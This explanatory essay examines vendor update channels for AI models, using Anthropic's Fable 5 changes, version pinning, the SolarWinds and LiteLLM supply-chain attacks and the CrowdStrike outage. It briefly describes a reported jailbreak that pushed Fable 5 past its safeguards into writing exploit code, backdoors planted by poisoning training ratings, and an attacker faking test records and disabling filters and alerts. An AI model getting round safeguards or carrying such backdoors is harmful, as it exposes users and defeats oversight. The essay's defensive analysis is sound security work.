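# Vendor updates to AI models after delivery: a means of safety and a supply-chain risk

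## How a vendor can change an AI model after delivery

Companies that sell AI models usually keep some power over them after the sale. A vendor can replace the model, change the instructions it runs under, adjust the filters around it, or cut a customer off. An update channel is any route by which a vendor can change or withdraw a product once the customer has begun to use it. Ordinary software has had update channels for decades. The main argument for them is that flaws turn up after release and somebody has to be able to fix them. But the same channel can also deliver a mistake or an attack. The question is whether the vendor's continuing power makes customers safer, and under what conditions it makes them less safe.

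The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and made several such changes to it in two months. It launched the model with a hidden limit on one kind of request, then promised within days to make the limit visible. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched the model off for everyone on June 12 and brought it back on July 1 with a new filter. In August it loosened a different filter. Anthropic made all of these changes on its own side, so customers had nothing to install.

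### What the vendor can reach

A language model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A vendor can change them by training the model further or replacing it with a different one. Much of what customers notice, though, comes from other parts of the system.

One of those layers is the system prompt, the plain-text instructions that a model receives before the user's message, which are easy to edit. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make the model less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later. A vendor can also change default settings. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from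 high to medium in March because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking.

Filters are mostly classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. They are one kind of safeguard against harmful use; others include training the model to refuse requests and monitoring accounts. A vendor can retrain a filter without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, for the August change, staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, built new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model. A vendor can also use filters to make two products from one model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and at launch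 went only to a small group of trusted partners.

Usage rules set what the customer may do with the model and what the vendor may do with the customer's data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company conceded that this "carries real costs for us with customers". A vendor can also change the rules to restrict access to a feature. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations on its self-serve service for fine-tuning (training a model further on a customer's own examples). Active existing customers cannot start new training jobs after January 6, 2027.

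A product name may also refer to different models at different times. OpenAI offers developers a model called chat-latest. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists its release on May 5, 2026 and further snapshots on May 28, June 24 and August 6. OpenAI also changed which model the name tracks, from ChatGPT's latest "Instant" model in June to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers in August. It recommends other names for production work.

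Finally, a vendor can revoke access to a model. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

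### How far version pinning protects a customer

The usual defence against unwanted change is version pinning, in which the customer stays on one named version until it chooses to move. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot and that a new version gets a new ID. Older Claude models also have aliases, which are shorter names that point to the newest snapshot. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved an alias within a week of a new release, and it advised customers to use specific versions in production.

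Pinning a model ID fixes the model's weights but little else. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each next word from the model's predictions) can all change under a fixed ID, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. OpenAI made such a change in March 2026, when it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images. It kept the model's name and told customers that no action was required. Customers presumably welcomed the fix, but they had no way to decline it.

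Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews. It makes exceptions for safety or compliance. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI lists no reason for the shorter period. It says some developers may be able to keep a model longer by arranging dedicated capacity. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice, and requests to a model fail once it is retired.

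The failure can also affect the customers of companies that build on the model. Make, which lets businesses link applications into automated workflows, is a deployer, an organisation that builds a service on someone else's model. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Make had to warn its own users, in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, that workflows built on those models would stop working.

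### Hosted, delivered and open-weight models

What a vendor can change after delivery depends on where the model's weights are. A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, and customers use it over a network, often through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A delivered model's weights run in an environment that the customer or its contractor controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and keep. The table shows what is typical for each, though contracts and technical arrangements can change this.

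| What changes | Hosted model | Delivered model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | At once. The customer may see nothing, and can refuse only by pinning, until the version retires. | When a new file goes in. The customer can see it and refuse it, unless updates install themselves. | Only in new releases. Existing copies stay as they are. |
| System prompt | At once in the vendor's own apps, often unseen. API customers mostly write their own. | With a new installation. The customer can usually read it and delay the change. | Whoever runs the model writes it. |
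| Filters | At once. The customer sees them only if the vendor shows them, and cannot refuse. | With a new installation, which the customer can test and delay. | The vendor has no hold. Users can leave filters out. |
| Usage rules | As fast as the contract allows. The customer can read them; refusing usually means leaving. | As fast as the contract allows. A customer who refuses may still have a working copy. | New terms for new releases. Old copies are hard to police. |
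| Version behind a name | At once or within days. A pin avoids it. | When the customer installs it. | At the next download. A saved copy does not change. |
| Access | Within hours. The customer notices and cannot refuse. | The vendor can end support and the licence. The file keeps working unless it must check in with the vendor. | The vendor cannot recall copies. |

The middle column somewhat overstates the customer's control. Many organisations install updates automatically, so a right to refuse them is of little use. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats updates as a separate security stage from first delivery because they "propagate automatically, often without manual review".

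The categories are even less distinct when a cloud company hosts the model. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services run Claude models themselves and set their own retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's. They are not fully independent of Anthropic, though. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms in July, customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry still had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there.

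### Why new weights are not a software patch

A patch to ordinary software changes particular lines of code, so someone with the source can compare the old and new lines, work out which functions they affect, and concentrate testing there. Training an AI model can slightly change a great many of its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and no single weight corresponds to a behaviour such as "writes valid dates". A list of every changed weight therefore does not show what the model will do differently. A vendor that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests more often may also unintentionally change how it formats tables.

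An update can raise a model's overall score while making it worse at a particular task. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) draws on earlier research into these "negative flips". It also cites a measurement by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as the model produced it fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Such a drop matters to a customer who feeds the model's output straight into another program, even if the model has become better at programming in the meantime.

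Chishti and colleagues then ran 25 prompts of their own on seven Claude models. Database and login code held up well across models, but tasks that required strictly formatted data failed in new ways. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. They took this as a sign that Anthropic had silently changed something on its servers. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. They worked by hand through the web interface, with three to five runs per prompt and no fixed version identifier, and they found elsewhere that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another. The failure is better evidence that new weights, a new filter, a server change and chance can all look alike to a customer.

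Vendors publish release notes but seldom provide a machine-readable account of which behaviours changed. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers therefore run their own tests, grouped by what could go wrong, and hold back a new version until it passes. In their example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, every piece of structured output must be valid, and a security audit must find no violations. They admit that the thresholds are based on intuition. The approach also requires that the customer can keep using the old version while the tests run.

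Vendors can also have trouble tracing the effects of a change. Anthropic's staff began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, and at first they could not reproduce the problem in their own use of the tool or in their tests. They eventually traced it to three changes to the product around the model. InfoQ notes that the weights and the API were unaffected. The changes involved only a few settings and lines of text that Anthropic had written itself, yet tracing their effects took weeks. The effects of a new set of weights should be harder to trace.

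### Four ways the channel does harm

An outsider can take over the update channel by breaking into the vendor, or into a company between vendor and customer, and sending out a malicious change as if it were a routine one. The standard protection is code signing, a cryptographic signature that shows who issued a file and that it has not changed since. The vendor computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the customer uses a matching public key to check the signature against the file it received. The check fails if even one weight has been altered. Signing does not help if the attacker steals the key or gets in before the vendor signs, as happened in the SolarWinds attack of 2020. The practice is also immature for models. Batzolis and colleagues point to the lack of widely adopted standards, which leaves many models in circulation with no integrity check. Customers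 of a hosted model never receive the weights, so they have nothing to check.

Insiders can change a model without breaking in. An employee with the right permissions can edit a system prompt or switch off a filter. Someone who rates answers during training can corrupt those ratings so that the model learns a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions chosen by whoever planted it. This is slower but harder to spot, and the finished file still carries a valid signature. Batzolis and colleagues also describe how an outside attacker who compromised one release system could put a poisoned model into the pipeline, make the test records show a pass, switch off the filters and silence the alerts. A trusted engineer would already have some of the access that attacker needs. The customer's protection against insiders depends mostly on the vendor's internal controls, such as a rule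 that no one person can release a change alone.

Most documented problems in hosted services come from vendor mistakes rather than attacks. In August 2025, for example, three separate faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's answers. InfoQ (2025) reports that one of them misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The usual remedies are a staged rollout, in which the vendor sends an update to a few systems first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong, and rollback, a return to the earlier version. Both depend on someone noticing the problem, so the slow diagnosis of the Claude Code complaints matters.

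Fourth, the vendor may deliberately make a change that the customer does not want. Fable 5's hidden limit is an example. The system card, a long safety document released with the model, disclosed that Anthropic had made it less effective on requests to help build frontier AI models. In a passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the company argued that the limit was a way to enforce its existing terms, which forbade using Claude to develop competing models. But users would get a deliberately weakened answer with no sign that it had been weakened. Anthropic estimated that the limit affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers objected within hours. One of them, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose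 access in an underhand way. Anthropic apologised and said it would now openly send such requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ship sooner. This problem will recur. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces that reasoning, welcomes the reversal and would have preferred no such restriction at all. The limit was in place from launch and Anthropic had disclosed it, though deep inside a 319-page document, so no customer's service suddenly got worse. But a vendor could use the same mechanism to add a limit later without disclosing it. Signing and staged rollout would not protect customers against this, because the change would be authentic and work as intended.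 Customers would have to rely on their contracts, use another supplier or hold the weights themselves. Deliberate vendor control was also at issue in the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026.

The June shutdown only partly fits the fourth category. Anthropic acted deliberately and against its customers' wishes, but it also acted against its own wishes and said publicly that the government was wrong. A vendor's good intentions therefore only partly protect a customer, because anyone who can compel the vendor can also use the channel.

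### The harm of having no channel

But without remote access, a vendor cannot itself fix a dangerous flaw found after delivery. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, wrote code to exploit one. By the time the model returned, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding. Every user got the classifier at once. If the weights had been on customers' own machines, each customer would have had to install it, and anyone who wanted to use the bypass would have had good reason not to.

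It is less clear how much harm this repair prevented. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and saw no risk beyond those other public models already posed, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Although the episode is good evidence that a vendor can repair a hosted model quickly, it does little to show that this flaw was dangerous.

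Being able to update a model after delivery also affects what a vendor is willing to release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that it could narrow the filter later, and it estimates that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A vendor that publishes its weights cannot fix its safeguards later, so it must be confident in them at release or accept the risk. Anthropic's caution limited what biologists could do with the model. Even after the August update, the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

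## The SolarWinds attack of 2020

In 2020, intruders used a routine software update to break into US government agencies and companies around the world. The update was for Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. SolarWinds, the American company that makes Orion, built the update, signed it and posted it on its website without knowing that it contained a backdoor. Orion was an attractive target because it needs wide access to the networks it manages. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that administrators commonly give Orion powerful accounts across the whole network. In April 2021 the US government attributed the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

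### How the backdoor got into the update

SolarWinds never established how the intruders first got in. About five months after the attack became public, it said the likely routes were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee. The date of entry is also uncertain. Krebs on Security (2021) reported the company's early estimate of September 4, 2019. SolarWinds later found signs that the intruders had been inside its email and software development systems since January 2019 or earlier.

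The intruders did a trial run in October 2019. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, an Orion release from that month contained changes that seem to have been made only to test whether inserted code would appear in the finished product. The intruders began inserting the real backdoor, which investigators call Sunburst, on February 20, 2020.

A build server runs a compiler to turn the source code that programmers write into files a customer's computer can run. The intruders put a small program called Sunspot on SolarWinds' build server and left the company's stored source code unchanged. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that SolarWinds hired, reconstructs what the program did. Sunspot started whenever the server started, and once a second it checked whether Microsoft's build tool was running. If so, it read the tool's memory to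 find out whether the job was Orion. If it was, Sunspot replaced a single source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a version that contained Sunburst, waited for the build to finish and put the original back.

The intruders tried to avoid causing a failed build, which would have led a developer to investigate. Sunspot computed fingerprints of the original file and the replacement, and made the swap only if both matched the expected values. The inserted code switched off compiler warnings for its own lines. The operators could also make Sunspot finish its current task and quit, which was safer than killing it halfway through a swap. A programmer who reviewed Orion's stored source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong.

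### From download to break-in

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made the attack public on December 13. FireEye, a security company, found that SolarWinds had signed one of the files containing the Sunburst backdoor with its own certificate on March 24. Administrators downloaded the backdoored update from SolarWinds's website as usual. More backdoored releases followed, and in June the intruders, still undetected, removed Sunburst from the build system.

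Once installed, Sunburst did nothing for 12 to 14 days. It then checked that the machine belonged to a corporate network and that certain analysis and antivirus tools were not running. If the machine passed, Sunburst looked up a web address under a domain that the attackers controlled. The address contained a code for the machine and the name of the organisation's internal network, so the lookup showed the attackers whom they had reached. The attackers used their reply to choose their victims. One kind of reply switched Sunburst off permanently, and another directed it to a server from which the attackers could copy files, run programs and disable security services. Sunburst disguised this traffic as Orion's normal usage reports.

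The attackers never used the update to hack most of the customers who installed it. SolarWinds' records showed that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version, and the company later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of them through Sunburst. Some of the 18,000 had never installed the file, and others ran it on servers with no internet connection. SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of the address lookups and had an interest in a low number, though it says US government estimates were similar. The estimate also excludes victims the same group reached by other means. CISA found cases of password guessing and was investigating similar break-ins at organisations that did not use Orion.

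Being so selective probably helped the attackers stay hidden, since each active infection gave someone another chance to notice. SolarWinds later identified two support cases that may have been related to Sunburst. In one, the company, the customer and two outside security firms investigated suspicious activity together but did not find the cause. SolarWinds learned of the attack on December 12, almost nine months after it signed the file.

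The first repairs bypassed the update channel. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected machines. By December 15, several companies had arranged for the attackers' domain to return one of the responses that switched Sunburst off. This did not help organisations where the attackers were already using other means of access.

### Why the signature was valid

The signature correctly showed that the Orion update came from SolarWinds and had not changed since signing. Sunspot had inserted the backdoor during compilation, before SolarWinds signed the update, so the attackers did not need to steal the signing key. The signature could reveal only changes made after signing, such as on the download server or in transit to the customer.

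The attackers abused signatures again inside some victims' networks. According to CISA, they took over the certificate that an organisation uses to sign login tokens, which let staff into email and other services. They then issued themselves tokens, which the services accepted as genuine.

### What the proposed remedies would have caught

Of the usual proposals, reproducible builds fit this attack best. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical file. A second party can then repeat the build and compare the files. The malicious code was in SolarWinds' finished product but not in its source code, so a rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a different file. SolarWinds has since adopted a version of this idea, building its software in three separate environments with separate login credentials and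 comparing the results. An intruder would now have to carry out the same attack in all three.

But a rebuild reproduces whatever is in the source code, so it would not catch a backdoor that an intruder or employee had put there. Customers of closed-source software also cannot do the comparison themselves, because they do not have the source. They have to trust the vendor's comparison or one done by an outside party to whom the vendor gives access.

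Build provenance is a signed record of the source code, build system and steps that produced a file. An industry framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can trust such a record. A basic record would not have helped with Orion, because it would have listed the right source code and build server but omitted Sunspot. SLSA's stricter requirements might have helped. They call for each build to run in isolation, so that nothing left from one build can affect the next, whereas Sunspot depended on a long-lived server where it could restart itself. But an intruder who controlled the underlying build platform could still have tampered with every build.

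Another proposal is to require several independent signers, so that a customer's computer installs an update only if, say, two out of three keyholders have signed it. Stealing one key would then not be enough to get a malicious update installed. This would not have stopped Sunburst if all the signers had simply signed the file from the build server, because that file already contained the backdoor. If each signer had first built a separate copy and compared it with that file, any one of them could have detected and reported the tampering.

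The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for update systems, built on the assumption that some signing keys will eventually leak. It divides the signing among several roles, so someone who steals the key on the download server cannot use it to approve new software. The most important keys can stay offline, and the vendor can require several people to use them together. The signed lists of available files also carry version numbers and expiry dates, so an attacker who takes over the download server cannot pass off an old, vulnerable version as the latest one or hide a new version for long. None of this would have stopped the compromised Orion update, because SolarWinds itself intended to publish that file.

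### The LiteLLM attacks of 2026

Attackers have since used simpler means to compromise the release channels of AI software. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call models from many vendors through one interface. Developers usually get it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions there. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that ran as part of LiteLLM's automated checks.

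According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the attackers used a stolen PyPI token, a credential for uploading packages, to publish the first malicious version of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC and the second 13 minutes later. The second version ran every time Python started, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. A bug made it launch copies of itself until the computer crashed, which is how researchers at FutureSearch found it at 11:48. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery 69 minutes after the first upload. On either account, the malicious versions were available for a tiny fraction of the time that Sunburst was. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with the other software it needs, were not affected because the image uses fixed versions of its components.

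Provenance would have been much more useful against the LiteLLM attack than at SolarWinds. The attackers apparently uploaded the files directly with the stolen token, so LiteLLM's build system would not have produced a record for them. An installer that required such a record would have rejected both versions.

In October attackers compromised LiteLLM again, and this time that check might have failed, because a hijacked release pipeline can produce genuine-looking provenance for a malicious file. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that a leaked key, which nobody had revoked, let them steal tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM's developers keep their code, and hijack the pipeline. Requiring approval for a release helps only if an attacker who can push it cannot also approve it. According to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh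 Supply Chain Attack*, the attackers used the stolen tokens to do both, and their malicious packages reached Docker users as well as PyPI.

In November, attackers also hijacked the official PyPI package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, which developers use to build AI agents, and released two malicious versions in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). These attackers were after passwords and keys, but malicious code inside a package like LiteLLM could also read or rewrite the prompts and answers that pass through it. A customer who had fully verified a model's weights could therefore still get altered answers.

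### How far the remedies carry over to model weights

Signing and TUF carry over to AI models almost unchanged, because neither depends on what is in the file. TUF's protection against old versions would stop an attacker from quietly replacing a delivered model with an earlier one that had weaker safeguards. The same protection may frustrate customers who find a new model worse for their purposes, because they can go back through the update system only if the vendor keeps the older model on its current signed list.

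Reproducible builds are hard to apply to AI models. Compiling a program twice takes little computing power, but training a leading AI model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and few organisations could afford to repeat it as a check. Even an exact repeat would probably give different weights, because the chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers can vary from run to run. The resulting differences are tiny at first but grow during training. Developers can force small models to train identically each time, but this becomes slow and difficult for large ones.

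The steps after training are easier to check. Vendors often convert weights to another file format or round them off so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A second team can repeat these steps and compare the results. The comparison would be worthwhile because the obvious AI version of Sunspot would wait until a model had passed its safety tests and then swap the weights before release. A vendor could catch this by recording a fingerprint of the weights it tested and tracing the released file back to them. The fingerprints would have to be stored where an intruder in the release system could not edit them.

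A model's provenance record can include its training data, code and starting weights. This would reveal whether someone had swapped the dataset after the vendor approved it. But if an attacker plants poisoned examples in the data before the vendor takes its fingerprint, the record will be accurate and the model may still have a backdoor. A programmer who had opened the altered InventoryManager.cs could have read the extra code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Independent signers can confirm that the released model is the one that passed the tests, but they cannot vouch for behaviour that the tests never triggered. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists signed files and reproducible builds among the defences against tampered weights and hidden triggers, but also lists the integrity of model files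 among the field's open problems.

With a hosted model, the vendor can do all of this internally, but the customer has no file to compare. An outside auditor with access to the vendor's servers could check that the running model matches the approved one, though the customer would then have to rely on the auditor.

### The case for delaying updates

Customers who installed Orion's Hotfix 5 update received the backdoor, and those who stayed on Hotfix 4 did not. This seems to suggest that customers should be slower to update. Massacci (2021), in *The Right to Stay Unpatched and the Need to Design for Failures*, goes further and argues that many updates are unnecessary. Hotfix 5, released on March 26, 2020, concerned nine of Orion's 38 components. A customer who used none of the nine might not have needed it, but vendors tend to bundle security fixes with everything else. Massacci wants regulators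 to give customers a legal right to refuse updates and to make vendors liable when a flaw in one component lets an attacker into the rest of the system. He also notes that old software can be safer than new. In 2014 researchers found a flaw in Tomcat, a widely used web server, that did not affect versions from 2011 because they lacked the feature that contained it.

Trent Jaeger, of Pennsylvania State University, replies in the same article that the backdoor could also have arrived in a major new release. He argues that updates also remove flaws that customers never hear about. Vendors have told him that they deliberately mix fixes with new features so that attackers cannot easily see what was wrong. This is a drawback of Massacci's proposal, because a security fix that ships alone shows attackers where to look on every machine that has not installed it. Massacci and Jaeger agree that "ignoring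 updates is a gamble, much as applying updates is a gamble."

Massacci's argument supports skipping unnecessary updates better than it supports waiting. Sunburst stayed dormant for up to two weeks, so a customer who waited a fortnight to see whether others had problems would have seen none. A customer who installed every update seven months late would have installed Hotfix 5 in late October, about seven weeks before anyone disclosed the backdoor. Keeping an old version also carried risks, since Massacci's table of releases shows that those without Sunburst, including Hotfix 4, were still vulnerable to a separate threat called Supernova. But CISA recommended that organisations rebuilding Orion after the attack install all later updates within 48 hours of release.

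AI vendors could separate fixes from other changes more easily than SolarWinds could, because they can change a model's filters and weights independently. Version pinning already comes close to what Massacci wants, though he would presumably object that customers cannot refuse new filters.

### What waiting costs

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, tried to measure how much protection a customer loses by updating late. They used more than 500 reports on 86 advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that pursue chosen targets, often on behalf of a state, to build a database of 352 hacking campaigns between 2008 and January 2020. Of these campaigns, 162 exploited a software flaw, and 119 of those used only flaws that were already public, contrary to the common view that such groups rely mostly on secret ones.

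They then chose five common Windows products, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Acrobat Reader, and worked out month by month which versions a company would have had installed under different update policies. A campaign counted as a potential success if it exploited at least one version the company was running. The results below are therefore the chance that an attack works when a group has already targeted the company.

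| Update policy | Updates over 12 years | Campaigns that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every update at once | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every update, one month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Every update, three months late | 350 | 72–75% |
| Every update, seven months late | 337 | 86–88% |
| Only after a flaw becomes public, one month late | 44 | 61–67% |

The estimates are ranges because most reports give only the month of an attack. The low figure assumes that an update released in the same month arrived before the attack, and the high figure assumes that it arrived after. Di Tizio and colleagues report that waiting a month multiplies the odds of compromise by 4.9. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The probability rises by less, from 22% to 58%, a factor of about 2.6. If same-month updates are assumed to arrive after the attack, a company that updates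 at once does only slightly better than one that waits a month (58% against 64%). Much of the benefit of updating quickly seems to depend on what happens within the first few weeks, which monthly data cannot show.

Another reason for caution is that the five products cover only about 70 campaigns, or 44% of those that exploited a flaw. The researchers also assumed that a campaign, once started, continued until 2020, which probably makes slow updating look worse than it is.

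The study's more serious limitation for SolarWinds is that it treats every update as harmless. The researchers found five campaigns that came in through a compromised supplier, but left them out of the comparison because none exploited a software flaw. The study therefore measures the risk of delaying updates without counting the protection that delay can give against malicious ones. Five campaigns out of 352 suggests that malicious updates were rare compared with attacks on known flaws. That may be an undercount, since supply chain attacks are hard to spot, and the data end before the attackers put Sunburst into Orion.

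The last row of the table may be the most useful for a customer worried about both dangers. A company that updated only in response to published flaws installed about 12% as many updates as one that installed every update a month late, and it was about equally exposed. Installing fewer updates also gave it fewer chances to install a backdoor. A company that can install every update immediately might still do better, but few can. In a survey the researchers cite, only about a quarter of organisations updated weekly, and most of the others updated monthly.

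### When waiting helps: an example

A rough calculation can compare the risk of installing a malicious update with the risk of waiting to install a fix. All the numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose that one update in 1,000 is malicious, and that installing a malicious update costs the customer $2 million, as does a break-in through a flaw the customer has not yet fixed. The chance of such a break-in for each week of waiting is 1 in 10,000 for a routine update and 1 in 100 for an urgent fix to a flaw that attackers are already using. Suppose also that 80% of malicious updates are discovered within the first week and the rest only after many months.

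If the customer installs at once, the expected loss is 0.001 × $2 million, or $2,000. If it waits a week, the expected loss from a malicious update falls to $400, but the customer stays exposed to the old flaw, which adds $200 for a routine update and $20,000 for an urgent fix. The middle column of the table shows what happens if all malicious updates are like Sunburst and go undiscovered for months.

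| Wait | Routine update, 80% found in a week | Routine update, none found for months | Urgent fix, 80% found in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| One week | $600 | $2,200 | $20,400 |
| Four weeks | $1,200 | $2,800 | $80,400 |

With these numbers, a short wait is sensible for a routine update and a bad mistake for an urgent fix. Waiting four weeks is worse than waiting one in every column, because the extra time uncovers no more malicious updates. In general, waiting pays if

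chance the update is malicious × share discovered during the wait × loss from a malicious update

is greater than

chance of a break-in during the wait × loss from a break-in.

In the example, a week's wait breaks even when the weekly chance of a break-in is 0.08%. If a malicious update did ten times as much damage, which is plausible for a program with Orion's access, the break-even point would rise to 0.8%, still below the 1% assumed for the urgent fix.

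The share discovered during the wait is important and varies widely between attacks. It was effectively 100% within a day for the LiteLLM packages of March 2026, but zero for more than eight months for Sunburst. It also depends on what other customers do. FutureSearch found the malicious LiteLLM version because it had installed it. If every customer waited a week, some attacks would be discovered a week later, unless someone was inspecting or testing updates in the meantime. A staged rollout addresses this by ensuring that someone installs each update before the rest.

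How much it helps to wait before installing new model weights probably depends on what the customer is worried about. If an update breaks the format of a model's output, thousands of users will run into the problem within days, so a short wait helps a lot. A backdoor that responds only to a phrase known to the attacker could go unnoticed for as long as the attacker chose not to use it, so waiting would help very little.

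## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024

On July 19, 2024, a routine update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services, so airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a September 2024 hearing, includes an insurer's estimate that the outage affected a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and caused $5.4 billion in losses.

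### A slow path and a fast path

CrowdStrike's Falcon product puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack and block it. Updates reached the sensor by two paths.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor itself gradually. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company put each version through automated and manual tests, ran it on its own computers, released it to early adopters and then offered it to all customers. Customers could choose to run the latest version or either of the previous two, and could set this separately for different groups of machines.

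The fast path carried what CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, which describes patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike sent this content in small data files 10 to 12 times a day. After an automated check, each file went to all customers at once. The setting that held back new sensor versions did not apply to these files, so a hospital that kept its most important machines two versions behind still received the faulty file. Those machines would have been unaffected only if they still ran a sensor version older than 7.11, which CrowdStrike had released in February.

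The two paths differed because CrowdStrike did not treat the patterns as code at the time. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told the committee that this was because it regarded them as configuration data. The files contained only data, but they changed what a powerful program did, and bad data can crash a program as easily as bad code can.

### Twenty inputs instead of twenty-one

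Version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this feature listed 21 fields that a pattern could check, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. This did no harm at first because the early patterns all had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read that value.

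On July 19 CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of named pipe activity, the sensor looked up the 21st item in a list of 20. It treated whatever came after the list in memory as an address, tried to read from that address and crashed the computer.

Several checks had missed the mismatch:

- The tool that built the sensor did not compare the number of fields in the definition with the number in the code.
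- Developers used a fixed set of 12 automated test cases, and all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- A stress test in March used a pattern that matched any value.
- The checker compared the new patterns with the definition, which said 21, and passed them.
- The sensor did not check that an item existed before trying to read it.

Microsoft's certification of the sensor did not catch the problem either, because it used the pattern files that existed at the time. CrowdStrike had more confidence in the fifth and sixth patterns for the same feature because the first four had worked without trouble.

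Meyers called this a "perfect storm", which rather understates how avoidable it was. Checking that a list has a 21st item before reading that item is elementary programming. CrowdStrike could also have loaded the new file into a sensor on a test machine, which would probably have crashed almost immediately. Instead it relied on a checker that compared the file with a description of the sensor, and the description was wrong.

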